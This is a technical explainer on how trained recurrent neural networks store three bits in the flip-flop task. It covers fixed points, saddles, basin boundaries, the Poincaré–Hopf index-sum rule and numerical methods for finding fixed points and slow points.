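# How trained recurrent networks solve the three-bit flip-flop task

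## The task, and the terms needed to describe a network that solves it

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back to one another, so its response to an input depends on what came earlier. Neuroscientists train such networks on small, well-defined problems and study how the networks solve them, partly in the hope of learning how a brain might do it. In the three-bit flip-flop task, a standard problem of this kind, the network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels, and each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding input channel. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) set out the version that later studies follow.

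A programmer could solve the task in a few lines of code by storing one variable per channel. A trained network instead has only units and weighted connections between them. Training specifies the target outputs but not how the units should produce them.

### Three bits and eight memory states

In electronics, a flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. One signal sets the bit, another resets it, and the circuit holds its value in between. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) uses the same terms for the neural version, where a positive pulse is the set command and a negative pulse is the reset command. The table shows ten time steps of the three-bit task, starting after earlier pulses have left all three outputs at −1.

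| Step | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
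| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The pulse at step 5 changes nothing because output 1 is already +1. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018), which describes a software toolbox for analysing trained networks, states that a pulse flips its bit only if its sign is opposite to the bit's current value. The pulse at step 4 arrives on channel 3, so outputs 1 and 2 must keep their values. This is difficult in a recurrent network because a pulse on any channel can disturb every unit.

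The table also shows why the task needs memory. At steps 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10 the input is the same three zeros, yet the correct output is different each time, so no rule that uses only the present input can succeed. A short window of recent inputs would not be enough either. In the simulations of *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), each channel has a 5% chance of a pulse at each time step, and a trial lasts 100 steps. Pulses on a channel are therefore 20 steps apart on average, and the chance that a given channel stays silent for 60 steps in a row is about 5%. Such training does not require memory to last indefinitely, however, because a network that held its bits for 100 steps and then lost them would score perfectly.

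Three independent bits have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of signs, and each combination is one memory state. The eight states can be pictured as the corners of a cube. Each corner has three neighbours that differ from it in one bit, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 one-bit transitions, one in each direction along each of the cube's twelve edges. Transitions that change more than one bit happen when pulses coincide. At a 5% pulse rate, two or more channels pulse together in only about 0.7% of time steps, so nearly all transitions change a single bit.

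### The network

The activities of all the units at one moment make up the network's hidden state, a list of $N$ numbers for a network of $N$ units. In the discrete form, time advances in steps and each hidden state follows from the one before and the current input:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = F(\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{x}_t).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state and $\mathbf{x}_t$ the three inputs. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compares several choices of $F$. The simplest is the "vanilla" network, $\mathbf{h}_t = f(W^{hh}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + W^{hx}\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b})$, in which each unit adds together a weighted sum of all the previous activities, a weighted sum of the inputs, and a constant, then passes the total through a nonlinear function $f$. A common choice for $f$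 is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other choices of $F$ add gates, extra quantities that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the equation gives the velocity of the state instead of its next value:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + J\mathbf{r} + B\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \tanh(\mathbf{x}).$$

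The two traditions use different notation. In this equation, $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{u}$ the input, $J$ the matrix of weights between units and $B$ the matrix of input weights. The term $-\mathbf{x}$ makes every unit's activity decay towards zero, so the recurrent term $J\mathbf{r}$ must sustain anything the network stores between pulses.

*CORNN* (2023), which presents a fast method for fitting recurrent networks to data, uses a three-bit flip-flop network whose update lies between the two forms. The new activity is a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old activity plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the tanh term. With $\alpha = 1$ this is a vanilla network without the constants, and with a small $\alpha$ it approximates a continuous flow. When the input is zero and there are no constants, all these versions can rest only where $\mathbf{r} = \tanh(J\mathbf{r})$. So for given weights,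 the choice of form does not change where the network can rest, but it can change whether those resting points are stable.

The outputs come from a linear readout, so each is a weighted sum of the units' activities and has no memory of its own. The hidden state therefore has to store all three bits. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses networks of 64 units. The three outputs of such a network depend on at most three directions in its hidden state, so the state can move along at least 61 others without changing any output.

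Training runs the network on random pulse sequences and measures the squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. Backpropagation through time then traces this error backwards through every time step to find how each weight contributed to it. An optimiser changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

### Fixed points, basins and boundaries

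State space is the space of all possible hidden states, with one axis per unit. Each hidden state is a point in it, and a running network traces a path called a trajectory. Between pulses the input is zero, so the network's own dynamics determine how the point moves. A fixed point is a hidden state that these dynamics leave unchanged while the input stays constant, here at zero. In the discrete form this means $\mathbf{h}^* = F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{0})$, and in the continuous form the velocity is zero.

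Sussillo and Barak illustrate the idea with a system of only two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2.$$

Both velocities are zero at exactly three points: $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1/2)$ and $(-1, -1/2)$. A state that starts near either outer point drifts into it, so these two are stable fixed points, also called point attractors. Together they could store one bit. States approach the origin from the upper left and the lower right, then turn away towards one of the outer points.

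The Jacobian makes this precise. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics, and near a fixed point it gives a linear approximation to the motion. For the example it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A small displacement along an eigenvector of this matrix stays along that eigenvector, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ determines how fast it grows or shrinks. In continuous time the displacement changes as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it decays if the real part of $\lambda$ is negative. In discrete time each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$, so it decays if the modulus of $\lambda$ is below 1. A fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue meets the relevant condition.

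At both outer points, the two eigenvalues equal −1. At the origin they are about −1.37 (contracting) and +0.37 (expanding), so the origin is a saddle, meaning a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. A fixed point's index is its number of unstable directions, so this saddle has index 1 and a stable fixed point has index 0.

The choice of form can matter because the two tests differ. If $\mu$ is an eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix with each column scaled by the local slope of tanh, then the vanilla network's Jacobian has the eigenvalue $\mu$ and the continuous network's has $\mu - 1$. When $\mu = -2$, the continuous network returns smoothly to its fixed point after a small disturbance, while the vanilla network overshoots it by more at every step.

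The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of hidden states from which the network settles at that point. In the example, the boundary between the two basins, called the separatrix, is a curve through the saddle from upper left to lower right. The states on this curve flow into the saddle and form its stable manifold. The saddle's unstable manifold is the set of states that flow out of it, and it runs from the origin to the two attractors.

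In this picture, a pulse is a sudden push. Suppose it pushes the state straight to the right from the left-hand attractor, $(-1, -1/2)$. If the state lands at $(0.2, -1/2)$, it falls back to where it started, even though it has passed the midpoint between the attractors. If it lands at $(0.5, -1/2)$, it goes on to the other attractor. The boundary crosses that line at about $x_1 = 0.35$, and the final memory depends only on which side of the boundary the push ends.

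Small trained networks look much like this. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) trained a two-unit gated network on a one-bit flip-flop and found two stable fixed points and one saddle. A three-unit network trained on the two-bit task had four stable fixed points, one for each memory state.

In a network of $N$ units, a saddle of index 1 has a stable manifold of $N-1$ dimensions, which is enough to separate two regions of state space. Sussillo and Barak describe such a saddle as a funnel that draws in a large volume of states along its many stable directions and then sends them to one of two attractors. Saddles of higher index have stable manifolds with fewer dimensions, which cannot divide the space by themselves.

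The idea of representing memories as attractors is much older than the flip-flop task. In a Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory, the user starts the network from a partial or corrupted pattern and lets it settle. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, treat the whole basin as the representation of a memory, because the network recalls the same memory from any starting state inside it. A flip-flop network must also move from basin to basin in response to pulses while running continuously.

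Real networks also have slow points, which are hidden states that move so little on the task's time scale that they act almost as fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues count these as fixed points in their analysis. The distinction may not affect performance on trials of 100 steps, but it matters to a claim that a network stores its memories permanently.

### Viewing a hidden state in three dimensions

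Most published pictures of these networks use principal component analysis, because nobody can draw a space of 64 or 1,000 dimensions. The method takes a large sample of hidden states and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting each hidden state by its coordinates along the first three directions gives a three-dimensional view. In the flip-flop networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained, the trajectories in this view roughly trace the corners of a cube.

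The view can be misleading because it is a projection. Two trajectories that cross on the page may be far apart in the network's full state space, and a hidden state that seems to be at rest may be moving in a direction the plot omits. Sussillo and Barak point out that the brief excursions during input pulses lie largely outside their first three components, so they needed a separate plot to show one.

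### The canonical solution

Sussillo and Barak examined a single trained network of 1,000 units and found that training had produced eight stable fixed points, one for each memory state, with saddles on the boundaries between their basins. Between pulses, the hidden state rests at one of the eight points. A pulse whose sign is opposite to the stored bit pushes the hidden state across a boundary, and it settles at the neighbouring memory state. A pulse of the same sign displaces the hidden state within its basin, and it returns to the same fixed point. Huang and colleagues also found eight stable fixed points in their own trained networks, at the corners of a cube, and call this the canonical solution.

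The task as usually posed does not require a network to use the canonical solution. Huang and colleagues started from networks with that solution and altered the weights while preserving the outputs. In one resulting network, the eight fixed points had disappeared, and the hidden state kept drifting inside eight separate regions. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in treating stable fixed points with a boundary between them as a requirement of even the one-bit task. It remains open how reliably ordinary training produces the canonical solution, and why.

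## What holding three bits requires in theory

A designer can build the canonical solution by hand from three self-exciting units in parallel, each holding one bit. This design has many fixed points besides the eight that store memories. Some of its features follow from the task, but a trained network need not share those that follow only from the choice of parts.

### One unit that holds one bit

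Sussillo and Barak's equation, reduced to one unit with a connection of weight $w$ to itself, reads

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + w\tanh(x) + u.$$

Time is measured in units of the time constant, which is how long an unconnected unit's activity takes to fall to $1/e$ of its starting value. The self-excitation pushes the activity away from zero, and the decay term $-x$ pulls it back. With no input, the unit has a fixed point wherever the line $x$ meets the curve $w\tanh(x)$. That curve has slope $w$ at the origin and flattens on both sides. If $w$ is below 1, the two meet only at zero, which is a stable fixed point. If $w$ is above 1, the curve is steeper than the line at the origin and crosses it again on each side as it flattens, so there are three fixed points. The change at $w = 1$ is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which the fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones appear, one on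 each side.

With $w = 2$, the stable points lie at about $\pm 1.915$, and the unstable one stays at 0. The slope of the velocity is $+1$ at zero and about $-0.83$ at the stable points. A small displacement from either stable point therefore shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 1.2 time constants. The sign of $x$ is the stored bit.

To flip the bit from −1 to +1, the input must remove the stable point that holds the state. A positive input moves the negative stable point and the unstable point towards each other, and they meet at $x \approx -0.881$ when $u$ reaches $\sqrt{2} - \operatorname{artanh}(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.533$. A weaker input cannot flip the bit however long it lasts. An input of $u = 0.5$ moves the state from $-1.915$ only as far as about $-1.10$, and the state returns to $-1.915$ when the input ends.

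A stronger input must also last long enough to carry the state past 0. With $u = 1$, the state starts at speed 1, slows to about 0.47 near the place where the two fixed points vanished, and then speeds up again, reaching 0 after about 3.1 time constants. If the pulse ends sooner, the state falls back to $-1.915$, and if it ends later, the unit completes the flip without further input. Doubling the amplitude to 2 shortens the time to reach 0 to about 1.2 time constants. The same equation also explains why a repeated pulse doesn't change the stored value. If the unit already holds +1, a positive pulse of amplitude 1 raises the state to at most 2.99, and the state returns to 1.915 after the pulse ends.

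Discrete-time units can flip in a single step. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, designed a unit with the update $x_t = \tanh(3x_{t-1} + 6u_t)$, which has stable points near $\pm 0.995$. A pulse of the opposite sign changes the argument of tanh from about 3 to about −3, so the state lands almost exactly on the other stable point. A pulse of the same sign raises the argument from about 3 to about 9, where tanh is nearly flat, so the state barely changes.

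### Three units and 27 fixed points

A network of three $w = 2$ units, one per input channel, with no connections between them, has $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ fixed points, because each unit can rest at $-1.915$, 0 or $+1.915$ whatever the other two do. Dividing the coordinates of these points by 1.915 gives the grid $\{-1, 0, +1\}^3$. Each coordinate equal to 0 adds one unstable direction, so a point's index is its number of zeros.

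| Place on the cube | Index (number of zeros) | Fixed points | Contribution to the index sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Midpoints of edges | 1 | 12 | −12 |
| Centres of faces | 2 | 6 | +6 |
| Centre of the cube | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The corners are the memory states. Their basins are the eight octants of state space, and the boundaries between basins lie on the three planes where one coordinate is zero. For example, the saddle at $(0, +1, +1)$ lies between the memories at $(-1, +1, +1)$ and $(+1, +1, +1)$, which differ only in the first bit. Its stable manifold is the quarter-plane $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 > 0$, $x_3 > 0$, which is the whole boundary between their basins. Its unstable manifold runs along the edge to the two corners.

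Four basins meet at each face centre and all eight meet at the cube's centre, but these points matter much less for the task. The state comes near a face centre only when two channels pulse at almost the same time. For example, two equal pulses that start together from $(-1, -1, +1)$ carry the state diagonally across the face, through $(0, 0, +1)$. Since most pulses come alone, a network's dynamics around the face centres could be different without raising its training error much.

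Weak connections between the units would shift the 27 fixed points slightly without removing any, but strong connections can change which fixed points exist. Ceni and colleagues show this with a two-bit design of two discrete units, where each unit also receives the other's activity with a weight proportional to $b$. At $b = 0$ there are nine fixed points: four stable, four of index 1 and one of index 2. A positive $b$ favours memories whose two bits agree. As $b$ grows, the basins of the two mixed memories shrink, and Ceni and colleagues report that these memories stop being attractors at about $b = 0.47$.

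### The index-sum rule

The last column of the table adds up to 1, since $8 - 12 + 6 - 1 = 1$. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem makes this a general rule. In a bounded continuous-time system whose fixed points are all nondegenerate,

$$\sum_{\text{fixed points}} (-1)^{\text{index}} = 1.$$

"Bounded" means the state moves inward from anywhere far enough out. Continuous-time tanh networks meet this condition because the decay term $-\mathbf{x}$ grows without limit while the recurrent term cannot. "Nondegenerate" means the Jacobian has no zero eigenvalue at any fixed point, which excludes lines or surfaces of fixed points.

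One way to see why the rule holds is to increase a network's recurrent weights gradually from zero. At zero weight the only fixed point is stable, so the sum is 1. As the weights grow, fixed points typically appear or vanish in pairs whose indices differ by one, and the pair's contributions of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel. A pitchfork bifurcation replaces one stable point with two stable points and a saddle, which also leaves the sum at 1. No fixed point can arrive from infinity because the system is bounded.

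For a three-bit network with eight stable fixed points, the rule requires unstable points of odd index to outnumber those of even index by seven. A search that finds eight stable points and only five saddles of index 1 has therefore missed some fixed points. A correct sum suggests that the search is complete but does not prove it, because the search could have missed two points whose contributions cancel.

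Discrete-time networks need a small change. There the exponent counts only real eigenvalues greater than 1, and not every unstable direction. An eigenvalue of −2, the overshooting case, raises the index but leaves the point's contribution unchanged.

Applying the rule reveals an error in the account of the two-unit design. Ceni and colleagues describe the change near $b = 0.47$ as a collision that destroys both mixed memories and all four saddles. That would leave two stable points and the repeller at the origin, and their indices would sum to 3, not 1. In fact, each mixed memory merges with its two neighbouring saddles and becomes a saddle. At $b = 0.5$, the point $(0.86, -0.86)$ still satisfies the fixed-point equation, but one of its eigenvalues is now about 1.18. The five remaining fixed points give $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. The error does not affect the design, which works at smaller values of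 $b$.

### A different building block gives a different count

Ceni and colleagues also wanted to control how hard each memory is to leave, and could not see how to do so for every memory with one unit per bit. Their second design, which they built before analysing a trained two-bit network, therefore uses two units per bit:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \tanh\left(\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 4 \\ -s & 4 \end{pmatrix}\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \text{input to the second unit}\right).$$

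For $s$ between 0 and 2.15 this block has five fixed points instead of three: two stable points, two saddles of index 1 and a repeller at the origin. Raising $s$ moves each saddle towards its stable point, and at about 2.15 the two meet and vanish. At $s = 2$ the positive stable point is near $(1.00, 0.94)$ and its saddle near $(1.00, 0.73)$, so a small push is enough for the state to escape. An input weight of 1 suffices, compared with 6 in the one-unit design.

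The output also flips after a delay. It is read from the first unit, while the pulse reaches only the second. After a negative pulse, the output stays above 0.9 for four steps, counting the step of the pulse itself, then jumps to about −0.98 on the fifth. During those four steps, the state drifts away from the saddle.

Two independent two-unit blocks store two bits and have $5 \times 5 = 25$ fixed points: 4 stable, 8 of index 1, 8 of index 2, 4 of index 3 and 1 repeller of index 4. The sum is again $4 - 8 + 8 - 4 + 1 = 1$. The one-unit design stores two bits with only nine fixed points. Its blocks each have a single saddle that is used for flips in both directions, while a two-unit block has a separate saddle beside each stable point. The 25-point network therefore has one index-1 saddle for each of the eight one-bit transitions. Extended to three bits, the two-unit design would have 125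 fixed points, including 24 index-1 saddles for the 24 transitions. So two networks can both have eight stable points and produce the same outputs between flips, while one has 27 fixed points and the other 125.

### One bit spread over a thousand units

Trained networks usually spread a bit over many units. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* includes a trained one-bit network of 1,000 units that is simple enough to solve by hand. Its recurrent weight matrix has rank one, so two lists of 1,000 numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, determine the matrix. The recurrent input always pushes the hidden state along the direction $\mathbf{u}$.

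*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* assumes that the network is large and that the entries of its weight lists follow a joint Gaussian distribution with zero mean. The 1,000 equations then reduce to two. One variable tracks the recent input and fades when the input stops. The other, $\kappa$, is the position along $\mathbf{u}$, and once the input has faded it obeys

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{\sigma\kappa}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{2}q\kappa^2}}.$$

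Here $\sigma$ is the average product of corresponding entries in $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and $q$ is the average squared entry of $\mathbf{u}$. The second term rises with slope $\sigma$ at zero and then levels off, as $w\tanh(x)$ does, so $\sigma$ has the same role as $w$. Below $\sigma = 1$ the only fixed point is $\kappa = 0$. Above $\sigma = 1$ there are two more, at $\kappa = \pm\sqrt{2(\sigma^2 - 1)/(\pi q)}$, or about $\pm 1.38$ when $\sigma = 2$ and $q = 1$. The state decays in every other direction, so for $\sigma > 1$ the full network has two stable fixed points and one saddle with 999 stable directions.

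The evidence that training reaches this solution is indirect. With a learning rate of 0.05, the reduced equations closely match the full network's outputs and loss during training. With a learning rate ten times higher, or with the common optimiser Adam, the weights stop being Gaussian and the reduced model no longer reproduces the outputs. The study compares outputs and losses but does not search the trained network for fixed points, so the evidence for the three points comes only from the equation.

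Adding two more directions to this network does not by itself give three bits. If each bit has its own direction and $\sigma$, the directions do not overlap, and all the weights still follow one zero-mean Gaussian distribution, then the three directions share the same square root in the denominator. When the three values of $\sigma$ differ, at most one direction can be active at a fixed point, and only the pair of points with the largest $\sigma$ is stable. When the values are equal, the network can rest anywhere on a sphere of states. Neither case provides eight stable fixed points. Dividing the units into three groups, one per bit, removes the shared denominator and restores the 27-point arrangement. A low-rank network that learns the canonical solution must therefore develop structure that a single Gaussian population lacks.

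### What the task forces

Because only the hidden state can store the bits and the readout is linear, the eight memories must occupy different regions of state space. Any successful network must keep these regions apart for as long as the test lasts.

Stable fixed points are one way to do this but a finite test does not require them. Consider a gated unit with the update

$$h_t = a(1 - u_t^2)\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad a = 0.9999.$$

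A pulse of either sign makes the bracket zero, which erases the old value and writes the new one. During silence the value shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, so after 100 silent steps it is still 99% of its original size. Three such units would pass a 100-step test with a squared error of no more than about 0.0001 per output. Yet this network has no saddles or basin boundaries, only a single fixed point at the origin, to which every state eventually drifts. If $a$ were exactly 1, every state would be a fixed point and none would be attracting, so the network would hold its bits perfectly until noise moved them.

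Huang and colleagues' drifting network also performs the task without stable fixed points. Holding the bits indefinitely and correcting small disturbances is a stricter requirement than the usual training objective, but it still takes only eight separate attractors. Each attractor could be a small cycle instead of a fixed point, as long as the readout ignores the motion around the cycle.

A network with several stable fixed points must have boundaries between their basins. If a state settles at a stable fixed point, all sufficiently close states settle there too, so every basin is an open set. State space is connected, so two or more disjoint open basins cannot fill it. Some states therefore belong to no basin, including those on the boundaries.

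A boundary need not contain a saddle, however. In one dimension it must contain an unstable fixed point, because the velocity changes sign there. In three dimensions it can hold a cycle, as in this one-bit system, where $r$ is the distance from the $z$ axis and $\theta$ the angle around it:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1 - r^2 - 4z^2), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1.$$

The sign of $z$ is the stored bit, with stable fixed points at $z = \pm 1$ on the axis. The plane $z = 0$ separates their basins. The only fixed point on this plane is the origin, which repels in all three directions. Every other state on the plane spirals towards the circle $r = 1$ and keeps circling. The index sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which is consistent with the rule. A search for fixed points would find both memories but no saddle, because the boundary between the basins contains a cycle in place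 of one.

Cycles need some rotation in the dynamics, which a continuous-time network cannot produce if the connection from each unit to another has the same weight as the connection back. The state of such a network always moves downhill on an energy landscape, so even states on a boundary end at a fixed point. The 27-point design has this symmetry because its units are not connected to one another. Training generally does not produce symmetric weights, so trained networks can have cycles.

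In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) designed a landscape with four equal wells in a plane, then fitted a noisy network of 256 units so that its hidden state followed the landscape's slope within a two-dimensional subspace. A constant input tilts the landscape and makes the chosen well the deepest. When they changed the input halfway through a simulation, the state moved from one well to another. The input $u$ in the one-unit model tilts a two-well landscape in the same way, and one of the wells disappears when $u$ reaches its threshold of 0.533. Below that threshold, a ridge remains between the wells, and only noise can carry the state across it.

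This falls short of a flip-flop in one respect, because each input used by Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues specifies a destination regardless of the network's previous state. A flip-flop pulse sets only one bit, so the correct destination also depends on the other two bits already in memory.

That dependence limits how the memories can be arranged. The index-sum rule alone allows eight stable points with seven saddles of index 1, for a total of 15 fixed points. The eight memories cannot all lie along a line, however, because states moving along a line cannot pass one another. If a pulse sends two memories that differ in one bit to the same place, it must also send everything between them there, so no third memory can lie between them. The cube has twelve such pairs, one for each edge, but a row of eight has only seven adjacent pairs. With more dimensions, states can go round one another,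 and the rule does not exclude a three-bit network with 15 fixed points. Each transition does not need its own saddle either, because the input changes the dynamics while it lasts and a pulse may carry the state through a third basin on the way.

Some trained networks seem to depart from the full grid of 27 fixed points. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) trained networks with 20 state variables, only a few of which pass through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs defines a region in which the dynamics are linear, and a linear region can contain at most one isolated fixed point. Eight memory points therefore need at least eight regions, and so at least three ReLUs. The full grid needs at least five, because four ReLUs give only 16 regions.

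With six ReLUs, about 29% of directly trained three-bit networks had exactly eight stable fixed points, one within 0.3 of each corner of the cube. In those networks, only about 24% of the grid's saddles had a counterpart of the right type within the same distance. The figure was 28% for larger networks with ten ReLUs, and 41% for small networks that Tamura and Tanaka derived from the larger ones and retrained. The perfect match at the corners means little, because the small networks were included only if they had all eight stable points, so the low match at the saddles is more informative.

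Some of the missing three-quarters of the saddles probably still exist but have moved out of range. The grid has 19 points besides the corners, and 24% of 19 is fewer than five, but a bounded network with eight stable points needs at least seven saddles of odd index. This inference is uncertain because ReLUs do not level off as tanh does, so these networks may not be bounded and the rule may not apply to them.

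## How fixed points are found in a trained network

For three unconnected units, a little algebra gives all 27 fixed points. In a trained network, the equation $\mathbf{r} = \tanh(J\mathbf{r})$ couples hundreds of unknowns and has no general formula for its solutions, so researchers have to find them numerically.

### Why simulation misses the saddles

The simplest method is to run the network with zero input until its state stops changing. This finds stable fixed points, because every state in a basin of attraction converges to the same fixed point. Running the equations backward in time finds repellers, fixed points that are unstable in every direction. Reversing time reverses every velocity, so displacements from a repeller shrink instead of growing.

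Running the network forward or backward in time does not find saddles. Small displacements from a saddle grow in some directions and shrink in others, and reversing time only swaps the two. In a forward run, only states exactly on a saddle's stable manifold reach the saddle. For a saddle of index 1, this manifold is a surface with no volume, so a randomly chosen state has no chance of lying on it. Even if a state started there, rounding errors would soon push it off.

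Backward runs are also of little use in a large, randomly connected network like the one Sussillo and Barak trained, because such a network has saddles but no repellers. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian sum to $-N$ plus a weighted sum of the units' self-connections. Those connections are weak, so the total is far below zero and the eigenvalues cannot all have positive real parts.

### Minimising the speed

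Sussillo and Barak therefore replaced simulation with minimisation. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the velocity $d\mathbf{x}/dt$ at hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ with zero input. They define

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(\mathbf{x})|^2,$$

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at every fixed point, whatever the point's stability, and positive everywhere else. A saddle of the dynamics is therefore a lowest point of $q$, just as an attractor is.

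In the one-unit model with $w = 2$, $q$ is zero at $-1.915$, 0 and $1.915$, and peaks at $\pm 0.881$. From any starting state between the two peaks, descending $q$ leads to the unstable fixed point at 0, whereas running the model forward would move the state away from it.

To move downhill, an optimiser needs the gradient of $q$ and preferably its curvature as well. With $A$ for the Jacobian of $F$, these are

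$$\nabla q = A^{\mathsf T}F, \qquad \nabla^2 q = A^{\mathsf T}A + \sum_k F_k \nabla^2 F_k.$$

Sussillo and Barak used the Gauss–Newton approximation, which drops the sum and keeps only $A^{\mathsf T}A$, so it needs no second derivatives. It becomes exact as the search approaches a fixed point, because every $F_k$ goes to zero there. A full Gauss–Newton step changes the state by $-A^{-1}F$ when $A$ is invertible. In the one-unit model, such steps take the state from 0.3 to about $-0.040$, then to 0.00009, then to within $10^{-12}$ of the unstable point, whereas running the model forward from 0.3 takes it to 1.915. Far from a fixed point, a full step can overshoot, so practical optimisers limit the step length.

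Each minimisation finds at most one point, so the search needs many starting states. Sussillo and Barak ran the trained network on its task, recorded the hidden states it passed through, and started from a random selection of them. This directs the search towards fixed points that are likely to affect the network's behaviour. For the flip-flop task, they ran the network through all the transitions between memory states and found 26 distinct fixed points from 600 starting states.

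They accepted a result as a fixed point if its $q$ was about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, which they set to $10^{-30}$ for this task. That corresponds to a speed of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$, near the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Different starting states often lead to the same point, so the next step is to merge results that agree to within a small distance. The last step is to compute the Jacobian at each remaining point. For a tanh network its entries are

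$$A_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + J_{ij}\,(1 - \tanh^2 x_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The number of eigenvalues with positive real part is the point's index.

In a discrete-time network, $F$ denotes the update instead of the velocity, and the change in one step, $F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{0}) - \mathbf{h}$, replaces the velocity:

$$q(\mathbf{h}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{0}) - \mathbf{h}|^2.$$

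The minimisation uses the Jacobian of $F(x) - x$, but the stability test uses the Jacobian of $F$ and counts its eigenvalues with modulus above 1.

Values of $q$ from different studies are not directly comparable. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides the squared change by the number of units instead of by 2, which makes $q$ 32 times smaller for a 64-unit network in the same state. The update rule also affects $q$. If each step replaces a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of the old activity, the change per step is a tenth of the velocity, so $q$ is a hundred times smaller.

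### Slow points and ghosts

A minimisation can also stop where $q$ is above zero. The gradient $A^{\mathsf T}F$ vanishes in three situations:

- The velocity $F$ is zero. The state is a fixed point, and $q$ has its lowest possible value.
- Every entry of the Jacobian is zero. In a continuous-time tanh network this would require all connections between different units to be zero, so it does not happen in practice.
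- The velocity is not zero, but $A^{\mathsf T}$ maps it to zero. A small displacement in any direction then changes the velocity only at right angles to itself, which leaves the speed the same to first order.

Sussillo and Barak report that the last case is the most common source of local minima in recurrent networks, because it only requires the Jacobian to have one zero eigenvalue, with $F$ as a corresponding eigenvector of the transpose. (They describe $F$ as an eigenvector of the Jacobian itself, which is not strictly correct.) Such a minimum is a slow point if its speed is small on the task's time scale. It is often the "ghost" of a fixed point, a place where a small change in the weights would create one.

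They illustrate a ghost with two variables and a parameter $a$:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2.$$

At a fixed point, $x_1 = x_2$ and $(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 = -a$. With $a = -0.3$, there are two solutions, a stable fixed point near $(1.05, 1.05)$ and a saddle near $(-0.05, -0.05)$. As $a$ rises, they approach each other, and at $a = 0$ they meet at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation.

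With $a = 0.3$ no fixed point exists, but $q$ still has a local minimum at $(0.5, 0.65)$. The velocity there is $(-0.15, -0.15)$, so $q = 0.0225$. The Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0 along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ and eigenvalue $-2$ across it, along $(1, -1)$. (Sussillo and Barak give the second eigenvalue as $-\sqrt{2}$, but their own matrix gives $-2$.) Nearby states are therefore drawn quickly towards the diagonal and then drift along it. The ghost funnels trajectories into a common path, much as a fixed point would, but cannot hold them.

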